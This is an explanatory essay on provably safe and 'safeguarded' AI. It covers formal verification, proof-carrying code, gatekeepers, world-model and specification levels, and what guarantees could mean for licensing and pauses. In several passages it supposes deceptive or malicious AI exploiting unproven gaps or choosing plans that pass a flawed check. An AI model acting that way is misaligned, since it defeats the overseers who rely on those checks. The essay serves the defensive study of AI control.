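# Provably safe and safeguarded AI, and what it means for evaluation, licensing and pausing

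## What a safety guarantee for AI is, and where the idea came from

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for using mathematical guarantees to keep powerful AI systems under control. Under these proposals, an AI system should act only when someone can show, relative to a stated model of the world, that the chance of a defined harm stays below a stated limit. The goal comes from AI safety research, and the method comes from a branch of computer science called formal verification. In formal verification, people prove that a system has a certain property in every case its model allows, usually with a computer checking each step. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that engineers have long used this method for aircraft controllers and medical devices.

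Researchers disagree about how widely the method can be applied. Supporters, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, think tests alone cannot give enough confidence in systems that may one day be more capable than their testers. Sceptics doubt that anyone can describe the world, or harm, precisely enough for a proof to provide much assurance. This disagreement matters for policy because a government could demand a guarantee only if developers can produce one.

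### Formal verification in one small example

Suppose a program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n, one at a time, and we want to verify that it always returns n(n + 1)/2. A tester would run it on a thousand inputs and compare the answers with the formula. If they all match, the tester knows the program is correct for those inputs and has reasonable grounds for optimism about the rest.

A proof covers the rest as well. Before the program has added anything, its running total is 0, and the formula also gives 0. Now suppose that after k steps the total is k(k + 1)/2. The next step adds k + 1, and k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1) equals (k + 1)(k + 2)/2, which is the same formula with k + 1 in place of k. The formula holds at the start and every step preserves it, so it holds after n steps for any n. This form of argument is called induction. Quinn Dougherty (2025), in *Beliefs about formal methods and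 AI safety*, explains that induction applies far beyond arithmetic, because programs, like numbers, consist of simple parts that fit together in a finite number of ways. No general procedure can decide, for every possible program, even whether it will ever stop, but Dougherty replies that most real code is much simpler than the worst case.

A computer can check such a proof only if it is written in a formal language, where each line must follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A small trusted program can then check the result, called a proof certificate, so no one needs to trust whoever produced it.

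Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. *Provably safe systems* (2023), a paper by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that comes up often in this debate, explains why. A proof is a string of symbols, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. With two symbols, there are about a trillion strings of length 40. Splitting the task into two lemmas of length 20 cuts the search to about two million, which is why good mathematicians and provers break problems up. Checking a proof takes only one pass through the finished string. The checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, is about 300 lines of Python.

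This asymmetry makes proof attractive for controlling AI. A person can accept a proof from a source that deserves no trust, such as an AI system that may be deceptive, so long as the checker is sound. The proof may run to millions of lines that nobody reads, but a person does have to read the statement it proves. The essay *Asking the Right Question* (2026) presents this as a division of labour in which the human decides whether the short statement is the right one and the machine checks the long argument for it.

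But the statement can be right and still not describe a real computer. A computer that stores numbers in 64 bits will return a wrong sum in the example above once n passes about six billion, because the total no longer fits. The proof contains no error, but it applies to whole numbers of unlimited size, which the computer cannot store. Dougherty distinguishes the gap between a program and its specification, which a proof closes, from the gap between the specification and the world, which a proof does not narrow.

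### The 2024 definition

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach from programs to AI systems that act in the world. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. Without one, we can prove things only about inputs and outputs, such as that a chatbot never prints a certain string, but people mostly care about what happens afterwards. The model has to handle both uncertainty that can be expressed as probabilities (Bayesian) and uncertainty that can't (Knightian). It should cover every future effect that bears on safety and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The paper proposes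 that it encode a society's view of tolerable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier then establishes that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model, ideally with a proof for all inputs. If that isn't possible, the definition also allows a firm upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that becomes accurate as computation grows.

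One of the paper's examples is screening DNA orders. An AI system examines a sequence that a customer wants a laboratory to make. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the specification caps the risk that the sequence has a harmful use. The system may approve the order only if it can verify that the risk is below the cap. If the world model omits some way in which a sequence can cause disease, a dangerous order can be approved even though the proof is valid.

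The guarantee is therefore only relative to the world model, and the paper gives a simple formula for how errors in the model affect it. If a system is proved safe over n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the system is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in ten thousand, that is about 90% over a thousand steps and about 37% over ten thousand. These are lower bounds, since a wrong model need not lead to harm, but they show how quickly the guarantee weakens as the steps add up. The value of ε also has to come from evidence outside the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets others inspect them. That seems right, though it helps only if the model is simple enough to inspect.

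### What is the proof about?

People who argue about "provably safe AI" often have different theorems in mind. A proof could concern the AI model itself, each output the model proposes, or the infrastructure that a hostile AI might attack. An objection that rules out one of these proofs may not apply to another.

A proof about the AI model would show that the trained neural network, with its billions of numerical parameters, behaves acceptably on every input. Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, calls this a nonstarter. The evidence is a 2024 paper by Gross and colleagues on compact proofs, in which the computation needed for a proof grew almost with the cube of the network's width, even for a toy network on a toy problem. Some researchers are still working on guarantees about models. The abstract of a 2026 PLDI conference keynote, *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*,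 announced methods that certify particular properties of frontier models, such as whether the models write secure code. This is much less than proving a model safe, but the guarantees are said to generalise better than benchmarks do.

Tegmark prefers to replace the network with code that can be verified. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI* (2023), he described training a small neural network to add binary numbers, after which an automated tool extracted the learned method as ordinary Python code. The researchers then used Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data. The proof covers the Python code but not the network it came from, and people already knew the algorithm for addition. Tegmark called it a toy example. It shows that the approach is possible, but not that it would work for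 a language model.

A proof about an AI's outputs doesn't require understanding the network that produced them. The AI proposes an action, a piece of code or a plan, which is used only after a verifier has confirmed that it meets the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly include this approach by applying their definition to "the AI (or the AI's output)". Proving that a plan for one task is safe is much easier than proving that the whole system is, because the plan is usually much simpler. The hard part is then getting the specification right, since a plan can meet a faulty specification without doing what people wanted. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, found that automatic translations from ordinary language into formal specifications are mostly well-formed but often wrong in meaning.

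Proofs about infrastructure cover the systems an AI might attack, not the AI itself. A theorem might be that nobody can log in to a certain computer without valid credentials, or that a program controlling part of a power grid has no exploitable memory errors. If such theorems hold for enough of the systems that society depends on, a misbehaving AI, or a person using one, has less to attack. These specifications are comparatively easy to write, but the proofs don't protect against harms that bypass the verified systems, such as an AI persuading an employee to hand over a password.

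The distinction matters because some criticisms apply to only some kinds of proof. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like the complete rule sets that proofs need, and that data about starting conditions would be too poor even if they did. This is a serious problem for a proof that an AI-designed molecule is harmless. It has little bearing on a proof about login software, because the rules there are those of a programming language, which people wrote. Dougherty, for one, defends only proofs about outputs and infrastructure, and says the plan to write down human values and prove an AI correct against them is a straw man.

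### From proof-carrying code to the Bletchley summit

The technical idea behind these proposals came from work on operating systems about thirty years ago. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes a way for the kernel, the innermost part of an operating system, to safely run code from untrusted sources. The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy, and anyone who wants to run code in the kernel attaches a formal proof that the code obeys the policy. The kernel checks the proof once, then runs the code at full speed without further monitoring. Necula and Lee called this proof-carrying code.

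Necula and Lee's simplest example is a table inside the kernel in which each entry holds a tag and a piece of data. Visiting code may read its own entry, may change the data only if the tag is not zero, and may not access any other entry. They wrote these rules as a logical formula. They then tried the method on real network filters, and checking a proof took between 1 and 3 milliseconds. Code altered by an attacker would pass the check only if it still obeyed the policy. Proofs for these small filters could be produced automatically, but they described producing proofs as one of the most serious obstacles to wider use.

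Necula developed the idea in a 1998 thesis, and Tegmark and Omohundro took it up in 2023 with AI as the untrusted programmer. They trace their thinking to a 2013 paper by Omohundro on autonomous technology and a 2018 lecture by Tegmark on intelligible AI. They bet that machine learning would remove the old obstacle by finding proofs too complex for people to find. In their scheme, AI may write the code and the proof but never the checker. The scheme also uses provably compliant hardware, which is designed to run only programs that carry a valid proof or permission.

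Meanwhile David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, was planning a research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), first published that February, set out the programme's thesis. It centred on a gatekeeper, a verified system that stands between an untrusted AI and the world and lets through only outputs that pass a check.

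At the AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Dalrymple realised how similar their agendas were, according to the acknowledgements of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. That paper followed in May 2024 with 17 authors. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) then listed "guaranteed safety by design" among the field's research directions. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), a statement of the ARIA programme's thesis, its new director, Nora Ammann, judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and shifts the ARIA programme's focus to tools for verifying software and critical infrastructure.

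### The only path, or one of several

Tegmark and Omohundro subtitled their paper "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work). Their argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every structure that satisfies a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro reason that, because computers have finitely many states, there must be some way to violate any safety property that has no proof. A sufficiently powerful AI may find that way, and a malicious one will use it. They add that an adversary can manufacture evidence and manipulate beliefs but cannot prove a falsehood, so only proofs can be trusted completely.

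The theorem supports a weaker claim than the paper's subtitle makes. It establishes that a proof exists, but that proof may be too long for anyone to find or store. If no proof exists, that shows only that the axioms allow a violation. Whether the actual machine allows one depends on how well the axioms describe it, which is again the gap between specification and world. The paper's argument is strongest in its more careful claim that proof may be the only *guaranteed* solution to the control problem. Other methods might well work, but nobody could be certain beforehand that they would.

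Dalrymple and colleagues make a milder case. They argue that safety-critical AI needs quantitative guarantees and that empirical tests alone cannot supply them. But they recommend pursuing methods that need fewer resources, such as testing, alongside the ambitious ones, so that the best available protection is ready whenever dangerous capabilities arrive. They expect partial successes to be useful, and they concede that guarantees may also be possible by extracting a readable decision procedure from the network and proving things about that procedure.

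Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software-testing specialist who declined an offer to co-author the paper, thought even this claimed too much. In a comment on *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), Hatfield-Dodds supported the research agenda but called the paper "uncritically enthusiastic about formal verification" and doubted that any of its approaches would guarantee safety, because safety depends on the whole social and technical setting. Dougherty now describes formal methods as one slice of Swiss cheese among many, each with holes in different places. That view and the 2024 portfolio differ mostly on how much assurance a proof can provide.

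### Evaluations, safety cases, licences and pauses

To relate the guarantee to policy, we first need to define four terms. A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. Developers and governments use it to judge how dangerous the model could be. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A licence is a regulator's permission, which a developer must hold before training or deploying a system. A pause is a halt to some kind of AI development, for a fixed time or until a stated condition is met.

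Evaluations can reveal a danger but cannot rule one out, which a guarantee would do, at least for the harms its specification covers. In a safety case, a guarantee would be one piece of evidence among others. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists formal verification alongside expert judgement, and bases its quality partly on whether the verified model matches the system as built. A guarantee could also be a requirement for a licence. Tegmark has proposed making AGI illegal if it lacks quantitative safety bounds, as is the case for medicines. A regulator would then have to judge the assumptions as well as the proof and, as Ammann points out, check that the proof applies to the system being licensed. During a pause, people could work on a guarantee, or having one could be the condition for ending the pause. Omohundro signed the open letter calling for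 a pause, but expects any pause to be unstable and to gain only a little time, which he thinks people should spend building the pieces of provable safety.

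## Modelling the world the AI acts in

A regulator judging the assumptions behind a safety proof would find most of them in the world model. The model has to describe what could happen after any given output from the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues add that it must describe the world in enough detail to express the safety specification. It can leave out other details, which can make proofs easier but may make the model less accurate. For an AI system that runs a town's water pumps, the model needs tank levels, flows and pressures, but probably not the price of water.

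### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues sort world models into six levels by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The water pump example can illustrate all six.

At level 0 there is no world model. Developers train the AI on records of past pumping, and its assumptions about the town stay hidden in the training data.

Level 1 is a black-box simulator, such as a neural network that predicts the pressure in each pipe after a pump command. Engineers can compare its predictions with measurements, but they can't see how it produces those predictions. Many machine-learning methods also assign high confidence to wrong predictions in situations unlike those in their training data.

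At level 2, a machine-learning system generates many candidate models of cause and effect and gives each a probability. In one model, leaks might grow with pressure, while in another they might depend on the age of the pipe. Engineers test the system by checking that it gives a high enough probability to models they already trust, such as the textbook equations for flow in pipes. Bengio's plan to learn a probability distribution over theories starts at this level.

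Level 3 requires experts to audit the whole model, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Hydraulic engineers would check every equation and every assumed probability, such as the chance that a pump fails. A language model could write the first draft as a probabilistic program, code that includes random choices and so defines a probability for each outcome.

At level 4, a proof connects the model to fundamental physics. For the pumps, someone would have to prove that the simplified pipe equations leave out no flow that the laws of physics permit. Physicists could do this in layers, deriving the behaviour of water from molecules and the behaviour of molecules from atoms, but the computation would be immense. The central task is to put firm bounds on the error of each approximation, and Tegmark and Omohundro list it among their unsolved challenge problems. Because physics is unfinished, the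 specification must also keep the system within conditions where current theories are known to hold.

Level 5 again has no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. For example, the specification might be that the controller never sends "open" and "close" to the same valve in one message. This holds however the water behaves, so such a specification can't rule out a flood.

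Dalrymple and colleagues rank models that engineers write by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5, but by their own definitions a handwritten model with no proof linking it to physics seems to belong at level 3. They also expect real systems to mix levels, with strict models of sensors and looser ones of people. The guarantee is then only as strong as the loosest model the proof relies on.

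### Sound over-approximation

No model of a town's water use will be exact. Nora Ammann's essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) argues that a model doesn't have to be exact if it is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it includes every outcome that can happen, even if it also includes some that can't.

Suppose an AI controls the pump that fills a water tank. The tank can hold 100 units and now contains 60. The pump adds 10 units an hour, and residents draw between 0 and 8 units an hour. To prove that the tank won't overflow, we assume the worst case, in which residents draw nothing. After four hours the tank contains at most 100 units, so the AI may run the pump for up to four hours. The proof needs no forecast of demand within that range, but it can restrict the AI more than safety requires. If residents draw 5 units an hour, the pump could safely run for eight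 hours, but the AI may run it for only four. The proof also depends on the range being right. If a fire crew pumps water back into the tank, which the range excludes, the tank can overflow even though the proof contains no error.

The residents' demand is a case of Knightian uncertainty, because the model gives a range for it but no probabilities. Rain may have a probability, if long records support one. Suppose the pump runs for the next three hours, and there is a 1% chance that a storm adds 20 units in that time. The tank then reaches at most 90 units without a storm and at most 110 with one. Whether a storm causes an overflow depends on how much water residents draw, which has no probability. So the verifier works out the chance of overflow for every pattern of demand and takes the highest, which is 1%. In general, if B is the set of behaviours that the model allows and δ is the highest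 acceptable risk, the verifier must show that P(harm | b) ≤ δ for every b in B.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people this way more generally. The model contains a set of things a person might do, and the proof has to work for all of them. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism, which here doesn't mean randomness. The alternative, a model that predicts human behaviour accurately, would itself be an AGI, and nobody could expect to read and audit it.

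This works well when people can affect the system in only a few ways, such as by opening taps, but badly when the AI talks to people. Someone who has read a persuasive message might do almost anything, so the set of possible behaviours includes very harmful ones and no message can pass the check. One commenter on Ammann's essay asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Another proposed assuming that people are safe from any message shorter than a certain number of bits, but conceded that nobody knows what that number is. Ammann accepts that chatbots are a poor fit and recommends the approach for fields with solid science and little chaos, such as managing electrical grids and supply chains.

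### How small errors add up

Even a careful model may be wrong somewhere, so for a proof over n steps, Dalrymple and colleagues give a lower bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ on the probability that the model is right at every step. As long as the model has been right so far, it is right at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε, and multiplying this factor over n steps gives the bound. For small ε, the bound is close to e^(−εn), so it depends mainly on the product of ε and n.

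A controller that acts ten times a second takes a million steps in about 28 hours. If ε is 10⁻⁶, then εn is 1 and the guarantee by then is about 37%. If ε is 10⁻⁹, it is about 99.9%.

The calculation assumes that ε limits the chance of error at each step *given* that the model has been right until then. If ε only limits the chance of error at each step taken separately, the safe bound is 1 − εn. Over a million steps, this bound is zero for ε = 10⁻⁶, which guarantees nothing, and 99.9% for ε = 10⁻⁹.

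One way to find ε is to run the system and count the errors. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below ε, engineers need about 3/ε independent steps without an error. For ε = 10⁻⁹ that is three billion steps, or nine and a half years for one controller. A thousand controllers running in parallel could finish in less than four days, but the result would apply only to conditions like those of the test. Those conditions can change. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues note that people may start to drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

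A more serious difficulty is that the AI chooses the steps. A model's errors cluster in situations the modellers never considered. If an AI searches through many plans for one that scores well and passes the check, it may choose one that looks good only because the model is wrong about it. An ε measured in ordinary operation could then be far too low.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a similar problem in risk analysis, where any assessment gives the probability of a hazard assuming that its main argument is correct. Suppose a proof puts the chance of harm at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the world model omits something important, in which case the chance of harm is 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the proved figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the model is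 wrong.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could cause a catastrophe. It concludes that the upper limit on the risk depends mostly on the chance that the safety assessment is flawed. It lists miscalculation, faulty data and uncertain assumptions as possible flaws, and cites research that found flawed statistics in one in ten articles in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. A machine-checked proof nearly eliminates miscalculation, but it doesn't correct faulty data or uncertain assumptions in the world model it relies on.

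Developers can also reduce n by verifying a plan for the next hour only, then measuring the state of the system and verifying again. Errors still accumulate over a year of such hours, but engineers can correct the model along the way, and a monitor that compares predictions with observations can catch some of the remaining errors. I expect that estimating ε for anything more complicated than a well-understood machine will require a good deal of expert judgement.

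### The map and the territory

Dickson's central objection is that a proof can only be about symbols, not the world itself. For example, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory worked on the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, and used formal verification to show that bugs in its onboard software would not make it fail. They proved nothing about the descent, and a defective transistor could still have stopped the software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes only a fifth of the risk to software, so even perfect verification would not reduce the rest.

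Dickson's other examples concern models of the physical world. Self-driving cars use world models, but these are rough approximations, and no manufacturer guarantees that its cars won't crash. To show how hard it is to collect data about starting conditions, Dickson cites Google researchers whose map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues had conceded part of this point, noting in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics can't show whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells, which have to come from observation.

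Ammann replies that only exact predictions require complete starting data. This is partly right, since a proof about the water tank doesn't need the position of each molecule. But the proof does need to start from a reliable upper limit on the water level, and for a human body nobody has a list of all the quantities that need limits.

Ammann's example of a good simplification is a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot that learned to play in simulation. The hardest thing to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, which the engineers modelled by adding three imaginary springs. By Ammann's account, this was good enough for the robot to beat most people. A crude model can therefore support skilled behaviour, but Ammann acknowledges that this one has no certified limit on its error. A safety guarantee would also have to cover rare cases, which a robot can get wrong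 and still win at table tennis.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply more boldly that the AI systems people fear most are those that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be too. This inference seems too quick. An attacker's model only has to be accurate along one path to success, so it could omit other paths to harm that a safety proof has to cover. It could also be unreadable to the people who would have to audit it.

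The history of bridges supports the more modest claim that imperfect models of the physical world can make people much safer. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. However, the 0.4% is an observed rate and not a proved limit, and bridges rarely face an opponent who searches for loads that the designers overlooked.

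### Has the problem only moved?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds makes the related complaint that once a safety case depends on a world model, someone has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. To Hatfield-Dodds, this means "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Hatfield-Dodds recommends spending the effort directly on threat modelling: listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen.

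Shifting the problem from checking the AI to checking a world model can still help if the model is easier to check. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the rules of chess, which fit on a page, with a program that plays chess well, which is far more complicated. If the world model is similarly simpler than the AI, people can inspect it even when they can't inspect the AI, and they can reuse it with the next AI. This seems plausible for an electrical grid, but for a national economy or a conversation, the model may be no simpler than the AI.

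Hatfield-Dodds pressed this point in a comment on Ammann's essay, complaining that advocates talk about closed and well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but about the dangers of general AI when they argue that it is important. Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be tight enough to be useful, and asked for a demonstration instead of more papers. The feasible cases do differ from the feared ones, but self-driving cars are a counterexample to the claim that no useful over-approximation exists.

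*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed minimum safety requirements for every self-driving car. The scheme, developed at the car-technology company Mobileye, is called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front. It assumes that the driver ahead may brake at any moment, up to some maximum force, and that the car behind may keep accelerating for a short response time before braking with at least some minimum force.

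Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second. The car behind responds within half a second, accelerates at no more than 2 metres per second squared before responding, and then brakes at 4 or more. The car in front brakes at no more than 8. In the worst case, the car behind covers about 10 metres before it brakes and 55 metres while braking, and the car in front stops within 25 metres. The gap must therefore be at least about 40 metres. This calculation treats the human driver ahead nondeterministically, which means it covers everything the driver can do within the stated limits without predicting what the driver will do.

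David Manheim's essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* offers the scheme as a reply to critics who see no feasible use for provable safety. Manheim writes that if a car follows the rules, any accident will be attributable to the actions of others. This is a guarantee about blame, which is weaker than a guarantee that nobody gets hurt. It also fails if ice prevents the car behind from braking at 4, or if the car in front hits a wall and stops faster than any brakes would allow. Manheim added "modulo assumptions" to the title after a reader suggested "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning safety that holds if the proof's assumptions do. This qualified claim is consistent with Dickson's observation that no car comes with a guarantee against crashing. But the assumptions are few and measurable, so a regulator could test them one by one.

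### Can anyone prove that a DNA sequence is safe?

The sharpest dispute about world models concerns DNA synthesis. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro discussed a scenario in which terrorists use an AI to design a virus and hire a laboratory to make it. They wanted protection at every stage, with design software that would produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans" and DNA synthesis machines that would not operate without a proof of safety.

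Dickson answered that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus affects people is to simulate the virus and a whole human body over a period of years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes of a single, exceptionally simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds thought the proposal would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't yet know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

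Ammann replies that this confuses predicting an outcome with ruling one out. Predicting how often a patient will cough might require simulating the body, but showing that a virus can't infect people might not. A virus has to get into human cells, so we could pair each protein it encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius to see whether the pair lets the virus in. If no pair does, Ammann concludes that the virus isn't virulent. A coronavirus has about thirty proteins and human cells display a few thousand kinds, so the check involves roughly a hundred thousand pairs. Because the check is an over-approximation, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

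This is a much better proposal than simulating a body, but known viruses show that it isn't sound as stated. Influenza viruses attach to sialic acid, which is a sugar, not a protein. Ebola's viral protein binds to a human protein called NPC1 only after the cell has swallowed the virus particle, in the membrane of a compartment inside the cell. Infection depends on that step, and a check limited to the cell's surface would miss it. Dengue virus can enter immune cells with the help of antibodies from an earlier infection. That involves the virus, the antibody and a receptor on the cell, so a check of pairs wouldn't find it.

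Modellers could add sugars, internal membranes, antibodies and larger groups of molecules to the model. Each addition would close a gap and also cause more harmless sequences to be rejected. But virologists discovered these routes of infection by studying viruses that already infect people, and no theory guarantees that the list is complete. The software that predicts whether molecules bind also has no proved limit on how wrong its scores and likely structures can be.

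Some dangers don't involve entry into human cells. A sequence can encode a toxin such as ricin, or a virus that destroys wheat. A virus that can't infect people today may also mutate into one that can. Ammann presents the check as only the first part of a larger plan, in which laboratories would develop antibodies against each suspicious protein, refuse to make those that no antibody can neutralise, and monitor the environment for the rest. Ammann says this plan is too hard for current capabilities.

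Omohundro, commenting on the same essay, reads the 2023 proposal more narrowly. A biosafety board would list the sequences it considers safe, and the proof would show only that a synthesis machine can't make anything else. This is hard to reconcile with the original wording about designs, but it is more practical, because the proof would concern software and hardware, which people designed, and the board would be responsible for the biology. But researchers would have to wait for the board to approve every new sequence. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention machines that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. That would interfere less with research, but it wouldn't stop the machines from making other pathogens.

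### Building world models with AI

If people have to write every world model by hand, few systems will ever have one, so both sides of the debate care about how much AI can help write them. Dickson expected AI to be useful for finding proofs but thought it would not help much with modelling until superintelligence arrived, which would be too late to matter.

AI systems have become much better at writing proofs and verified code. Tegmark reported in November 2025 that success rates for automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in one year. When AI systems had to write the code as well as the proof, they succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in the programming language Rust and 27% in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. These results are weak evidence of how well AI systems can model the physical world.

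Ammann gives more direct evidence that AI can write models, citing WorldCoder, an AI agent that writes a model of its surroundings as a computer program. The assistants Ammann envisages would propose parts of a model, suggest corrections and generate surprising cases to expose gaps. Ammann would not automate the whole job, because a mistaken or deceptive AI could then build its errors into the model that others use to check its work. So Dickson's forecast looks too pessimistic about writing models, but not necessarily about checking them, because evidence that a model omits nothing important has to come from measurements and experiments.

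Under its 2026 thesis, which Ammann wrote, the ARIA programme puts much of its effort into this kind of modelling. Engineers already use many separate formal languages, such as differential equations for continuous change and Markov processes for random change. The programme aims to build a common foundation in which people and AI agents can combine these languages and represent both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. It redirected £18 million set aside for training AI models to these tools. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs, so the programme also funds software that helps people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

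The programme starts with cybersecurity, where the systems to be modelled are mostly software. It hopes to move on to energy, transport, medical devices and water supply, roughly as the tools become able to handle them. Its possible applications also include epidemics and the climate, but the thesis suggests that verification there may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness. A proof could then show that the parts of a climate model are consistent with one another, but scientists would still need observations to check whether the model is accurate.

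## Writing down what counts as safe

A world model describes what might happen, and a safety specification has to define which of those outcomes people would accept. For the water tank in the last section, the specification could be that the chance of an overflow today is at most 1%. This is easy to write because "overflow" means a level above 100 units. "Harm to a person" has no such simple definition, and most of the disagreement about specifications is about terms like that.

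### Specifications and reward functions

Much AI safety research describes good behaviour with a reward function, which scores what happens, and the AI tries to maximise its total score. A safety specification instead sets a condition that the AI's behaviour either meets or fails. Dalrymple and colleagues formally define a specification as a function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of a policy (the AI's rule for choosing actions) and a world model. The system passes if the number falls in a permitted range.

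They require specifications that an AI can satisfy completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". Suppose we reward the pump controller for every unit of empty space in the tank. An emptier tank always scores better, so the controller drains it and the town has no water. If we ask only for a 99% chance of no overflow, a controller that reaches 99% gains nothing by going further. This is why a specification can't include a score with no upper limit, such as total profit.

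An upper limit isn't quite enough, though. Although a probability can't fall below zero, an AI told to make the chance of overflow as small as possible could always try to reduce it further. To remove that pressure, the goal has to include a threshold at which the chance counts as small enough.

Specifications can also express some conditions that reward functions usually can't. For example, we may want an outsider to see the same thing on a computer's screen whatever secret key is stored inside. To check this, we must compare two runs of the system with different keys, and scoring each run separately isn't enough. Computer scientists call this kind of condition a hyperproperty.

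### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications, as they do world models, by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The examples below are for a robot that delivers medicines in a hospital.

| Level | Kind of specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Developers train the robot to deliver quickly |
| 1 | Human judges use their intuition | Nurses watch trial deliveries and rate how safe they look |
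| 2 | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | "Never endanger a patient" |
| 3 | Handwritten formal rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | The robot never exceeds 1 metre per second in a corridor |
| 4 | Formal logic in which neural networks supply the meaning of some words | The robot stays a metre from every "person", and a network decides what a person is |
| 5 | Formal rules that an AI composes from parts, with people auditing every part | An AI drafts rules for corridors, lifts and drug cabinets, and staff check them all |
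| 6 | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety properties | Experts formally define harm to patients, for anything the robot could do |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts | The rules settle every question about what the robot should do |

Level 2 resembles Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model on a written list of principles. Ammann objects, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, that nobody can tell exactly how such a list will affect the model's behaviour. At level 4, a valid proof can still fail to protect a patient whom the network doesn't recognise as a person, perhaps because a blanket covers them.

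The ranking combines precision with coverage, so a higher level isn't always safer. The speed limit at level 3 is exact, but a robot can obey it and still deliver the wrong drug. The instruction at level 2 is vague, but it does cover that mistake. Supporters mostly don't aim for level 7. Ammann wants specifications to state which conditions a system may enter in one setting, which is a much smaller task than writing down human preferences.

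### How to read a specification

For systems that involve chance, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a language called probabilistic computation tree logic. A typical specification in it looks like this:

P≤0.001 [ F≤T harm ]

P≤0.001 means "the probability of what follows is at most one in a thousand". F stands for "finally" and means "at some point in the future", and ≤T means "within T steps". "Harm" is a label the modellers attach to certain states of the world model. The whole line means "the probability that the system reaches a harmful state within the next T steps is at most one in a thousand".

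The choice of T matters as much as the choice of 0.001. If T is one hour and the system has the maximum permitted 0.001 chance of causing harm each hour, it will almost certainly cause harm within a year, because its chance of getting through all 8,760 hours without harm is less than 0.0002. If T is a year, the same formula permits harm about once in a thousand years.

Someone also has to decide which states count as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a starting point based on causal models, which describe how changing one thing would change others. Each outcome has a value between 0 and 1, and a default value represents what people would normally expect. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and some alternative action would have led to a better outcome.

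Suppose the default for a patient is 0.7. If the robot delivers the wrong tablets and the patient ends up at 0.3, when the right tablets would have led to 0.8, the robot has caused harm. It hasn't caused harm if the patient would have ended up at 0.3 with either set of tablets. It also hasn't if the tablets lead to 0.75 when a newer drug would have led to 0.9, because 0.75 is above the default. These results depend heavily on the default. If the hospital set it at 0.2, none of these outcomes would count as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that applying the definition in a complex world model would be "to put it mildly, a challenge".

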